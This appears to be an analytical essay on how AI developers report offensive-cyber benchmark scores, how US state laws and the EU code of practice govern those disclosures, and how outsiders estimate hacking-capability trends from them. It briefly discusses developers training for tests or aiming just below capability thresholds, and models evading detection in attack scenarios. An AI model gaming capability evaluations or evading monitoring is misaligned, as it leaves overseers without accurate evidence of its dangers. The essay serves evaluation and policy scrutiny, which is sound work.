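AI developers increasingly market their models' hacking ability to people who protect computer systems. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2-Codex as a model for "professional software engineering and defensive cybersecurity". Two months later, it described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model as a tool for coding, office work and "cyber defense".

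Defenders often get access first. Kovacs reported that Google initially offered Argon to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program. Astra went first to business customers with access to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cyber defense, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

For these customers, a high score on an attack test is a reason to buy. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defenders need working attacks to learn how serious a flaw is, which flaws to repair first and whether a protection holds. The paper also warns that the same ability lets less skilled people misuse software flaws. A score of 54.8% on ExploitGym therefore helps sell the model but also indicates how dangerous it is.

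Developers may publish cyber scores to help sell their models. This is a plausible inference from where the scores appear and whom the companies sell to, but the developers don't give it as their reason. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.5 announcement that cyber capabilities will spread widely and that the best path is to use them for defense. Anthropic has explained that it first demonstrated Mythos Preview's ability by having it search for unknown flaws because no public exploit test was hard enough. When ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out, Anthropic worked with their makers to test the model. The availability of better tests may also explain the increase in cyber scores during 2026.

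High scores can also hurt developers by pushing a model over a capability threshold and delaying its release, as happened with Astra. A company that sells to defenders therefore has reason both to publish impressive scores and to judge the model less dangerous than those scores suggest. OpenAI announced Astra's perfect ExploitBench score and its Critical verdict together, so it didn't play down the danger in that case.

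Marketing affects which scores get the most attention. OpenAI put Astra's perfect score on old flaws in the opening paragraph and its 39.0% on newer ones in a table near the end. Test makers can also gain from good results. In June, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind CyberGym, promoted the progress of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber on that test.

The choice of rival models matters as much as the choice of tests. Google compared Carbon with Fable 5.1, not Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. This is the right comparison for ordinary customers, but a security team with access to both companies' restricted programs needs a comparison with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI made a similar comparison in July, when its GPT-5.6 page listed Mythos 5 at 78% on ExploitBench and Sol at 73.5%.

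## What laws and reporting standards require

Developers have chosen most of what appears in their model cards and on their launch pages. The law now sets a low minimum for what they must tell the public. Three American states require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but none requires a score. The European Union's code of practice requires scores, but developers send them to a regulator.

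### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to report on dangerous capabilities. Smaller companies with equally large models only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

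A large developer must publish "summaries" of four things by the time it releases a new model:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- "the results of those assessments"
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework

A model card can contain all of this. The act doesn't mention scores, test names or numbers of attempts. The result of a risk assessment can be a conclusion, so a threshold verdict probably counts as a summary of it.

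The act's opening findings could support a stricter reading. In them, the Legislature complained that some developers' reporting wasn't "consistent and sufficient" and called for reporting that is "standardized, and objective", and a bare verdict is neither. But the binding part of the act sets no standard format, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice in these disclosures. The looser reading therefore fits the text better, and it also fits the bill's history. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

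A developer could also argue that the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not require it to summarize its tests of how much a model helps human hackers, which is what Google's cyber threshold is about. The definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For hacking, the model must carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The act lists expert-level help to humans only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

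SB 53 is stricter about timing. SpaceXAI published its card for Grok 4.5 six days after the model's launch in July 2026. If the model was above the computing limit and the company hadn't published the required summaries elsewhere, the delay violated the act. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, therefore wouldn't excuse a delay.

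The act also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may omit its scores but may not publish a verdict it knows the scores contradict.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duty to publish summaries is worded almost identically to California's, so a verdict would go about as far toward meeting it. The requirements for the safety framework are slightly stricter than California's, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds. Failing to publish a compliant document can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

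New York's more important addition is a power to make rules. The state office that administers the act may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The office could presumably require cyber scores this way without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. It requires the same summaries as the other two states' laws, but developers must provide them in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), neither of the other states requires this. The format would help researchers who collect results from many cards, but it adds no content, since a data file that lists only "below threshold" for cybersecurity is still machine-readable.

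Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. If a framework requires expert-led trials for any model that scores above 60% on a simulated network, and the developer skips them for a model that scores 65%, the auditor should report it. If the framework relies on "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does, the auditor can confirm that the right committee met and looked at the evidence, but has little basis for calling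 the verdict wrong. Frameworks with fixed score thresholds would make the audits much more useful.

The audits may also face a challenge, and Wilson Sonsini thinks they make the Illinois law more exposed to federal opposition than the other two.

### Redaction and access to the full version

All three states allow a developer to redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI could cite public safety to defend withholding the name of the browser that Astra broke into. The details Anthropic redacted about the speed of its research would more likely count as trade secrets.

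Because the laws require only summaries, a developer can avoid having to explain a missing score by never including it in its report. It has to give a reason only if it includes the score and then removes it from the public version.

In California and New York, the developer has to keep the unredacted version but doesn't have to send it to anyone, although a state attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. Both states regularly receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

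In Illinois, the auditor gets "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act" and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. That should include the scores behind a verdict if the auditor needs them to check whether the developer followed its framework. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the state the same copy. The state can ask for access to the report, but still with redactions, so the private auditor will see more than the state does.

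### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale hacking. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the act. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

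The code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), requires a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The developer also has to explain:

- what the tasks were, and how it ran and scored them
- how it tried to bring out the model's full ability
- how the scores compare with human performance, and between model versions and test settings

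For each relevant test, the developer has to provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office could use these to check, for example, whether a model solved a hacking task or found the answer online. The developer also has to include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and state the conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

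A bare verdict clearly does not meet this requirement. The developer must give the AI Office the report "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws", so it cannot redact trade secrets. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

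Even these rules don't guarantee a continuous series of scores. The comparison between "model versions" probably refers to versions of one model, since the code uses the phrase that way elsewhere. A developer could replace all its cyber tests between one flagship model and the next, report every new result in full, and still leave the AI Office without results from the same test for both models.

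The public gets far less information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the rule, which calls for the published version to include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards. A threshold verdict could pass as a high-level description. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers have to publish this summary only when it is needed to reduce risks, and not for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one.

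### Voluntary standards

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber thresholds covers how developers should reach a verdict, but not what they should publish. It recommends several kinds of evidence and lists five abilities that may indicate a model has crossed a threshold: planning attacks, discovering new exploits, writing complex malware, gaining greater access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. For each ability, the test is whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. If a model card says only "below the threshold", readers can't tell whether the developer assessed all five abilities or relied on a single quiz.

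The Forum's list of tests also shows that the industry is far from a common standard. Forum members cited nine benchmarks in connection with cyber risk, and seven of these were cited by only one company. The only one that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cited was SWE-bench Verified, which isn't a hacking test.

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests in model cards. To meet it, a developer must explain how a test relates to a real threat, how it built and graded the test, how it drew out the model's ability, what the model and a human baseline scored, and how the results led to the conclusion. A model card that gave only a verdict would meet almost none of these criteria.

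The STREAM checklist covers chemical and biological tests, which McCaslin and colleagues presented as a starting point. It was released without a cyber version. Most of its items would also apply to cyber tests, but a cyber version would need additional items on token budgets, internet access and whether the model must exploit the intended vulnerability, because these have changed cyber scores considerably.

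### One card under each rule

Suppose a developer has signed the EU code and is large enough for all these rules to apply. It releases a model called Larch, and the cyber section of the model card reads, in full, "Larch is below the threshold."

| Rule | Is the sentence enough? | What is missing | Who must get the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not quite | How the developer assessed the risk, the role of outside evaluators, other steps under the framework | Nobody |
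| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not quite | The same | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not quite | The same, in machine-readable form | The auditor from 2028, if needed for the audit |
| EU code, public summary | Probably, for the test results | A description of the safeguards | Nobody |
| EU code, report to the AI Office | No | All relevant results, methods and samples | The AI Office |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Can't be judged from the card | Evidence from several tests behind the verdict | Nobody |
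| STREAM, if adapted to cyber | No | Scores, test settings, human baseline, reasoning | The public |

The developer could probably meet California's requirements by adding three sentences: "We used automated tests and expert review to assess whether Larch could carry out a major cyberattack on its own. One outside company took part. Our safety committee approved the release, as our framework requires." This version is more informative, but it still doesn't include a numeric score.

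### The argument over publishing scores

Developers have a convincing reason to withhold details that could help attackers, such as the name of an unpatched product or the steps of a working exploit. The reason is much weaker for a total such as "10 of 22 targets", from which a criminal learns little beyond which model is good at hacking, and developers now advertise that themselves. Breakdowns by skill are harder to judge. An attacker could use Irregular's finding that Astra evaded detection only about half the time to plan around the weakness, but defenders can also learn from it that monitoring is worth the money.

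Published scores can also encourage developers to train for the test. Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorizing them, but developers still have an incentive to tune it for similar tasks. A law that required costly safeguards at a particular score could also encourage developers to aim just below it. A verdict based on judgment is harder to game in this way, but it gives the developer even more freedom to reach the answer it prefers. Outside testing is a better remedy for both problems.

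It is better to publish a confusing score with its test settings, as STREAM recommends, than to withhold it. Many published scores can mislead, such as OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76% in three months, but readers could discover the problem with that comparison only because OpenAI had described the test conditions in the card. Verdicts can mislead too, as the ratings of deep research and o3 did.

A more serious objection is that a duty to publish every result could discourage testing. A developer that expects bad headlines from a difficult test may not run it. The EU's approach reduces this risk by keeping the full results confidential, but the public then has to trust the AI Office to notice problems and act on them. Legislators could instead name a minimum set of tests that every large developer must run, and require the results to be published. A list written into a statute would age quickly.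 OpenAI, for example, withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after less than five months. New York's rulemaking power may work better, because an office can revise a list more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

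## Rebuilding the cyber trend from outside

People outside the AI companies who want to know how fast AI hacking ability is growing have to combine scores from different tests, verdicts without scores, and results from independent testers. OpenAI's CTF scores seem to show growth slowing by two-thirds within seven months, but much of the slowdown may come from the test itself. Outside measurements are more useful. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling in under five months, and that newer models then beat that trend. All of these measurements depend on developers for access to models or for published figures.

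### What each kind of disclosure is worth

| What the developer publishes | What a statistician can use |
|---|---|
| A score with its test settings | A point on the scale of that test |
| A chart without values | A point with some reading error |
| One score for a mix of tasks | A point on a scale that shifts if the mix changes |
| "Below the threshold" | An upper bound |
| "Above the alert threshold, below the critical level" | A lower and an upper bound |
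| "We cannot rule out the critical level" | No firm upper bound |
| Nothing, because the developer retired the test | A gap |

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60 points on a test and publishes only verdicts. Its January and May models are below the threshold, and its September model is above it. A growth curve has to pass 60 between May and September, but the score could have risen from 59 to 61 or from 20 to 95. Statisticians call such observations censored. Censored observations can improve an estimate that already has some exact scores, because they rule out curves that are too high or too low on a given date. Without any exact scores, they show roughly when the score crossed the threshold but almost nothing about how fast it was rising.

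Real cyber thresholds don't have a number like 60. OpenAI defines Critical in words, so nobody outside the company can place "below Critical" on the scale of ExploitGym or any other test. The reasons given for a verdict can help a little. In multi-day searches of hardened software, GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws but never built a complete working exploit, which OpenAI cited as evidence against a Critical rating. Astra later built one, so a reader can conclude that it was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but not how much better.

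OpenAI's verdicts give approximate dates for two threshold crossings. GPT-5.2-Codex was below High in December 2025, and OpenAI began treating its models as High in February 2026. GPT-5.6 was below Critical in July, and in August OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. The crossings were about five to eight months apart. That gap can't be converted into a growth rate without a measure of the distance between High and Critical.

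### A growth rate from three CTF scores

Outsiders can calculate the trend when a developer publishes exact scores. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 88.23% in March 2026.

Percentages are awkward for measuring growth because they can't exceed 100. A model that scores 27% can gain 49 points, but one that scores 76% has only 24 left to gain. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 76%, the odds are 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17, and the log-odds are 1.15. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero.

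| Model | Score | Odds | Log-odds | Monthly rise in percentage points | Monthly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27% | 0.37 | −0.99 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% | 3.17 | 1.15 | 16 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 88.23% | 7.50 | 2.01 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

A rise of 0.72 a month means the odds roughly doubled every month. The second interval lasted about three and a half months, from November 18, when OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), to March 5, when it published the GPT-5.4 card. During this time, the odds grew by about 28% a month. If the earlier rate had continued, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have scored about 97%.

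The growth rate fell by almost four-fifths in percentage points and by two-thirds in log-odds, so the log-odds scale removes some of the apparent slowdown but not most of it. There are at least three explanations besides slower progress.

One explanation is that the first rate was too high. Codex-Max could continue working after its context window filled up, which GPT-5 couldn't do. That gain came all at once, so it makes the first three months look fast and the following months look slow by comparison.

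Some tasks may also be faulty. If 10% of them are impossible, the highest possible score is 90%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking had solved 98% of the solvable tasks. With that maximum, the two monthly rates are 0.85 and 0.63, and most of the slowdown disappears. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how many CTF tasks are faulty, so readers can't choose between the two calculations.

The third is chance. OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks are in the set. If it has 50, and each model's results vary independently, the 95% intervals for the first and second monthly rates overlap, at 0.42 to 1.02 and −0.06 to 0.55. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because OpenAI ran every task 16 times and used the same tasks for each model, but outsiders can't calculate it without results for individual tasks.

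OpenAI's launch pages give a second series of CTF scores, which may use a different selection of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% in December 2025, GPT-5.4 scored 83.7% in March and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% in July. Progress slowed from about five percentage points a month to three, but on the log-odds scale it sped up from about 0.3 a month to 0.4. That acceleration depends on very few tasks. If Sol had scored 95%, the log-odds rate would have stayed almost the same. Percentages understate progress near the maximum, but log-odds magnify small differences there that may be due to chance.

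Across both series, the monthly rise in log-odds ranges from about 0.25 to 0.7. OpenAI's models clearly got better at these tasks, but whether their improvement sped up or slowed down depends on the scale, the series and the number of faulty tasks.

### Why coding scores can't fill the gaps

Developers publish more coding scores than cyber scores. If the two rose together closely enough, an outsider could estimate a missing cyber score from the coding scores.

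The correlation, r, is the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together. It is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Suppose a researcher has four releases with both a coding and a cyber score, and the correlation is 0.9. To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher converts r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n pairs. Here z is 1.47 and the standard error is 1, so the 95% interval for z is −0.49 to 3.43, which converts back to −0.45 to 0.998 for r. The data are compatible with almost any relationship, including a moderately negative one. With 12 releases and the same correlation, the interval for r narrows to between 0.67 and 0.97.

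Three models on the GPT-5.5 launch page show how unreliable small samples are. OpenAI published two coding scores and a CyberGym score for each.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Pro | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 64.3% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with CyberGym | 0.96 | −0.90 | |

Scores on one coding test correlate almost perfectly with hacking scores, while scores on another correlate negatively. Neither correlation means much, because with only three pairs of scores the formula for the standard error divides by zero.

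More releases would narrow the interval, but any two series that rise over time would still have a high correlation, even if they are unrelated. If coding scores rise by five points a year and cinema ticket prices rise by 50 cents a year, the correlation between them is 1. AI models improve at most things over time, so a high correlation between coding and hacking scores may show only that both went up.

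A better test compares the changes between releases. If coding and hacking are closely linked, an unusually large gain in one should come with an unusually large gain in the other. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 2.1 points and its CTF score by 16. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, they rose by 6.9 and 13 points. The larger coding gain came with the smaller CTF gain. On the log-odds scale, however, both gains were larger in the second period, so the direction of the result depends on the scale. Two changes are also too few to show whether the two are closely linked.

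Coding and hacking ability probably still overlap a lot, since writing an exploit requires programming. But a rough relationship between them doesn't help much with the releases that matter most, such as a model whose hacking improves much more than its coding. Coding benchmark series also have breaks and faulty tasks, as SWE-bench Verified did.

### How a linking test joins two series

A linking test is one taken by both older and newer models, or by models from several developers. If models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a new one, model B connects the two tests.

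The simplest method assumes that a model's log-odds on a test equal its ability minus the test's difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's launch-page CTF tasks, which is 3.38 in log-odds. Astra has no CTF score, but OpenAI ran both models on ExploitGym for Astra's launch, where Sol solved 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, a difference of 0.53 in log-odds. Adding 0.53 to Sol's 3.38 gives 3.91, so Astra would probably have solved about 98% of the CTF tasks.

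This estimate assumes that an improvement in ability raises the log-odds equally on every test, but OpenAI's other comparisons of Sol and Astra show that it doesn't.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in log-odds | Astra's implied CTF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 0.44 | 97.8% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.53 | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 1.59 | 99.3% |
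| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.76 | 99.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.86 | 99.8% |

The step from Sol to Astra is more than six times as large on Sandbox Bench as on SEC-Bench Pro. Part of this difference is chance, since Sol's single success on Sandbox Bench could easily have been zero or three. The tests also measure different skills, and the same improvement in a model raises scores more on some tests than on others. A statistician can estimate how much more if several models have scores on both tests, but can only guess if just one does.

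The implied CTF scores are all between 97.8% and 99.8%. Linking a new model to a saturated test is arithmetically possible but gives readers very little information, because all strong models get nearly the same score. Developers should therefore run the old and new tests side by side while the old one can still separate models.

### ExploitGym in different set-ups

ExploitGym is the most obvious link between developers' results, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all used it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 product page shows Carbon ahead of Astra and Opus 5.5. It also lists Gemini 4 Argon, which is only about three or four tasks behind Astra.

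The page doesn't describe how anyone ran the test. Astra's 42.4% is the same as OpenAI's own figure, so Google probably copied it. The comparison between Carbon and Astra therefore probably uses results from two different set-ups.

| Model | ExploitGym | Who published the score | Known settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.0% | The test's makers, May 2026 | 898 tasks, two hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | The test's makers, May 2026 | 898 tasks, two hours |
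| Mythos Preview | 17.5% | The test's makers, May 2026 | 898 tasks, two hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | OpenAI, mid-2026 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.7% | OpenAI, July 2026 | Six hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, September 2026 | Token limit, no time limit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, September 2026 | 869 tasks, offline, token limit, no time limit |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.0% | Google | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.8% | Google | – |
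| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.5% | Google | – |

GPT-5.5 appears twice. *ExploitGym* reports that it solved 120 of 898 tasks. OpenAI's own figure, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, is almost twice as high. The 12.6-point difference is slightly larger than Carbon's 12.4-point lead over Astra. Google's model may well be better at writing exploits, but a different set-up can produce a gap this large with the same model.

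The smaller number of tasks can't explain much. Even if GPT-5.5's 120 solved tasks included none of the 29 missing ones, its score would rise only from 13.4% to 13.8%. More working time is a more likely explanation, since OpenAI allowed six hours in July. The paper's main results also come from runs with standard defenses, such as the random placement of data in memory, switched off. Turning these on lowered the success rates substantially, so a developer that left some of them on would get lower scores with the same model.

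The paper also used different agent software for each developer's models: Claude Code for Anthropic's, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. This is reasonable for measuring what the best available combination can do, but the scores then reflect the quality of the software as well as the model's skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than half as many as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also stopped after 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 may have refused or given up early, so its score is weak evidence that it was worse at hacking.

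The total also doesn't show how the models' skills differ by type of task. Mythos Preview solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 overall, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the Linux kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved only 12.

Outsiders could remove most of these problems by running all the models with the same software and limits. A full run of GPT-5.5 would cost about $31,000 at the paper's estimate of $34.55 per task. A research group could afford that for a few models, but it would also need versions that don't refuse the tasks. Even ExploitGym, which academic researchers designed, needed the developers' help. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped to obtain the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

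ExploitGym may not remain useful as a link for long, because some of its flaws probably can't lead to a working attack. Its makers told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% could. If the true figure is 65%, Carbon has already solved 84% of the solvable tasks. The revised version that OpenAI used has fewer tasks and may have a higher maximum score.

### A link run by one outside company

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, is smaller than ExploitGym but probably better for comparing models from different developers. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores are comparable across developers, who publish them in their own documents.

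| Developer | Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 11%, later 9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 26% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
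| Anthropic | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 36.7% |

Epoch AI counts the v2 tasks in Google's Gemini 3 Pro report as part of this suite. Google counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, which is more lenient than using an average success rate, but a model that never succeeds scores zero under both rules.

The log-odds rose by about 0.4 a month from GPT-5.4 Thinking to Astra. The gains were large for GPT-5.5 and Astra and almost zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

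The suite has only 10 or 11 scenarios in OpenAI's cards, so a few of them can determine the result. If Irregular removed a scenario that Astra would never have solved, the model's rate on the old set would be 54% instead of 59%. Developers also decide whether to publish the results, so Irregular may have tested other models whose scores are unpublished.

### Epoch AI's index

In June 2026, Epoch AI used links on a larger scale to combine about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index, which mostly measures how well models can write exploits. It then fitted a straight line to the index values since early 2025 and checked how far above the line new models were.

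Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals are wide and overlap. Mythos Preview was very likely ahead of the trend, but its lead could be a single ordinary release cycle or more than a year.

The index avoids some of the mistakes that are easy to make with a simple list of scores. Epoch AI rightly treats OpenAI's CTF scores up to o3 and those from GPT-5 onward as two separate tests, since the tasks changed in July 2025. When OpenAI restated a model's score, Epoch AI used the newest figure. It also lowered the maximum score for two tests with doubtful tasks, to 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. The conclusions were the same with any ExploitGym maximum of 50% or more.

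Epoch AI still needs the developers' figures for much of the index. OpenAI produced the scores on its CTF tasks, its cyber ranges and its version of CVE-Bench, and Anthropic produced those on SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 blockchain programs that had been attacked. AISI, Microsoft, XBOW and academic groups supplied others. If developers stopped publishing scores, the index would lose several series, and verdicts alone couldn't replace them because the method requires scores.

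Incomplete disclosure is a problem even when the source is independent. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial attack in three of ten attempts, but it didn't give the average number of steps completed. Epoch AI's method was based on steps, so Epoch had to leave out this result, one of the most striking of the spring.

Epoch AI also looked for evidence outside the tests by counting newly recorded software flaws at 21 organizations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to search their own products. Serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These counts come from public records, so they don't rely on a developer's scoring. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a well-funded search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked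 program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear jump in exploit writing but no clear jump in finding flaws.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because outside groups had tested two versions of it. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

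AISI tested both versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the early version took over a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The early version completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It never completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial attack, because it got stuck in the office network that comes before the industrial equipment.

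In AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, the same as the early Mythos Preview. A reader comparing those two would have seen a tie, although the version available to customers succeeded twice as often. With ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be chance, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower and its other scores also suggest that it was more capable.

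GPT-5.5 also has two published results. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 card that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in AISI's testing, but AISI later reported three of ten. AISI may have tested again with a later version or different settings. Anyone who builds a trend from these figures needs to record which version of the model each one describes, because the model name alone doesn't identify it.

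AISI's CTF tests have the same small-sample problem. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later the early Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In the GPT-5.5 card, AISI's results come with margins of error:

| Expert-level tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 66.7% ± 15.9 |
| Solved within five attempts | 71.4% ± 19.8 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

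The percentages would fit 21 tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving 19 within five attempts and GPT-5.4 solving 15. The margins for the two models overlap in both rows. GPT-5.5 had the best result of any model AISI had tested with five attempts, but the second best with one. A claim that one model leads on AISI's tasks can therefore depend on which row the writer uses.

AISI runs its own tests, so its scores don't rely on a developer's grading, but it needs developers to give it access. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI a version with fewer refusals, which an ordinary researcher couldn't have obtained. A developer could withdraw such access or provide it too late for thorough testing.

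### Time horizons

Percentages from different tests have no common unit, so AISI has tried measuring difficulty in human working time. It estimates how long each task in its narrow cyber suite would take an expert, tests how often a model solves tasks of different lengths, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time horizon was 16 minutes.

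In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. A 16-minute horizon grows to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then considerably exceeded both trends.

By then the tasks were too easy to measure the models' limits. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The data therefore set a minimum for the models' time horizons but barely constrain the maximum, just as a verdict of "above the threshold" doesn't show how far above it a model is.

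AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare newer models with older ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes the trend more consistent, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. For the simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and expected that even more would help.

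Human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It had few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. However, the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out single models, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI points out that results from METR, which measures time horizons for software work, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This is some evidence that hacking and programming ability have grown at a similar pace. It doesn't show that one predicts the other for a particular model, because any two quantities that double at a steady rate will correlate almost perfectly.

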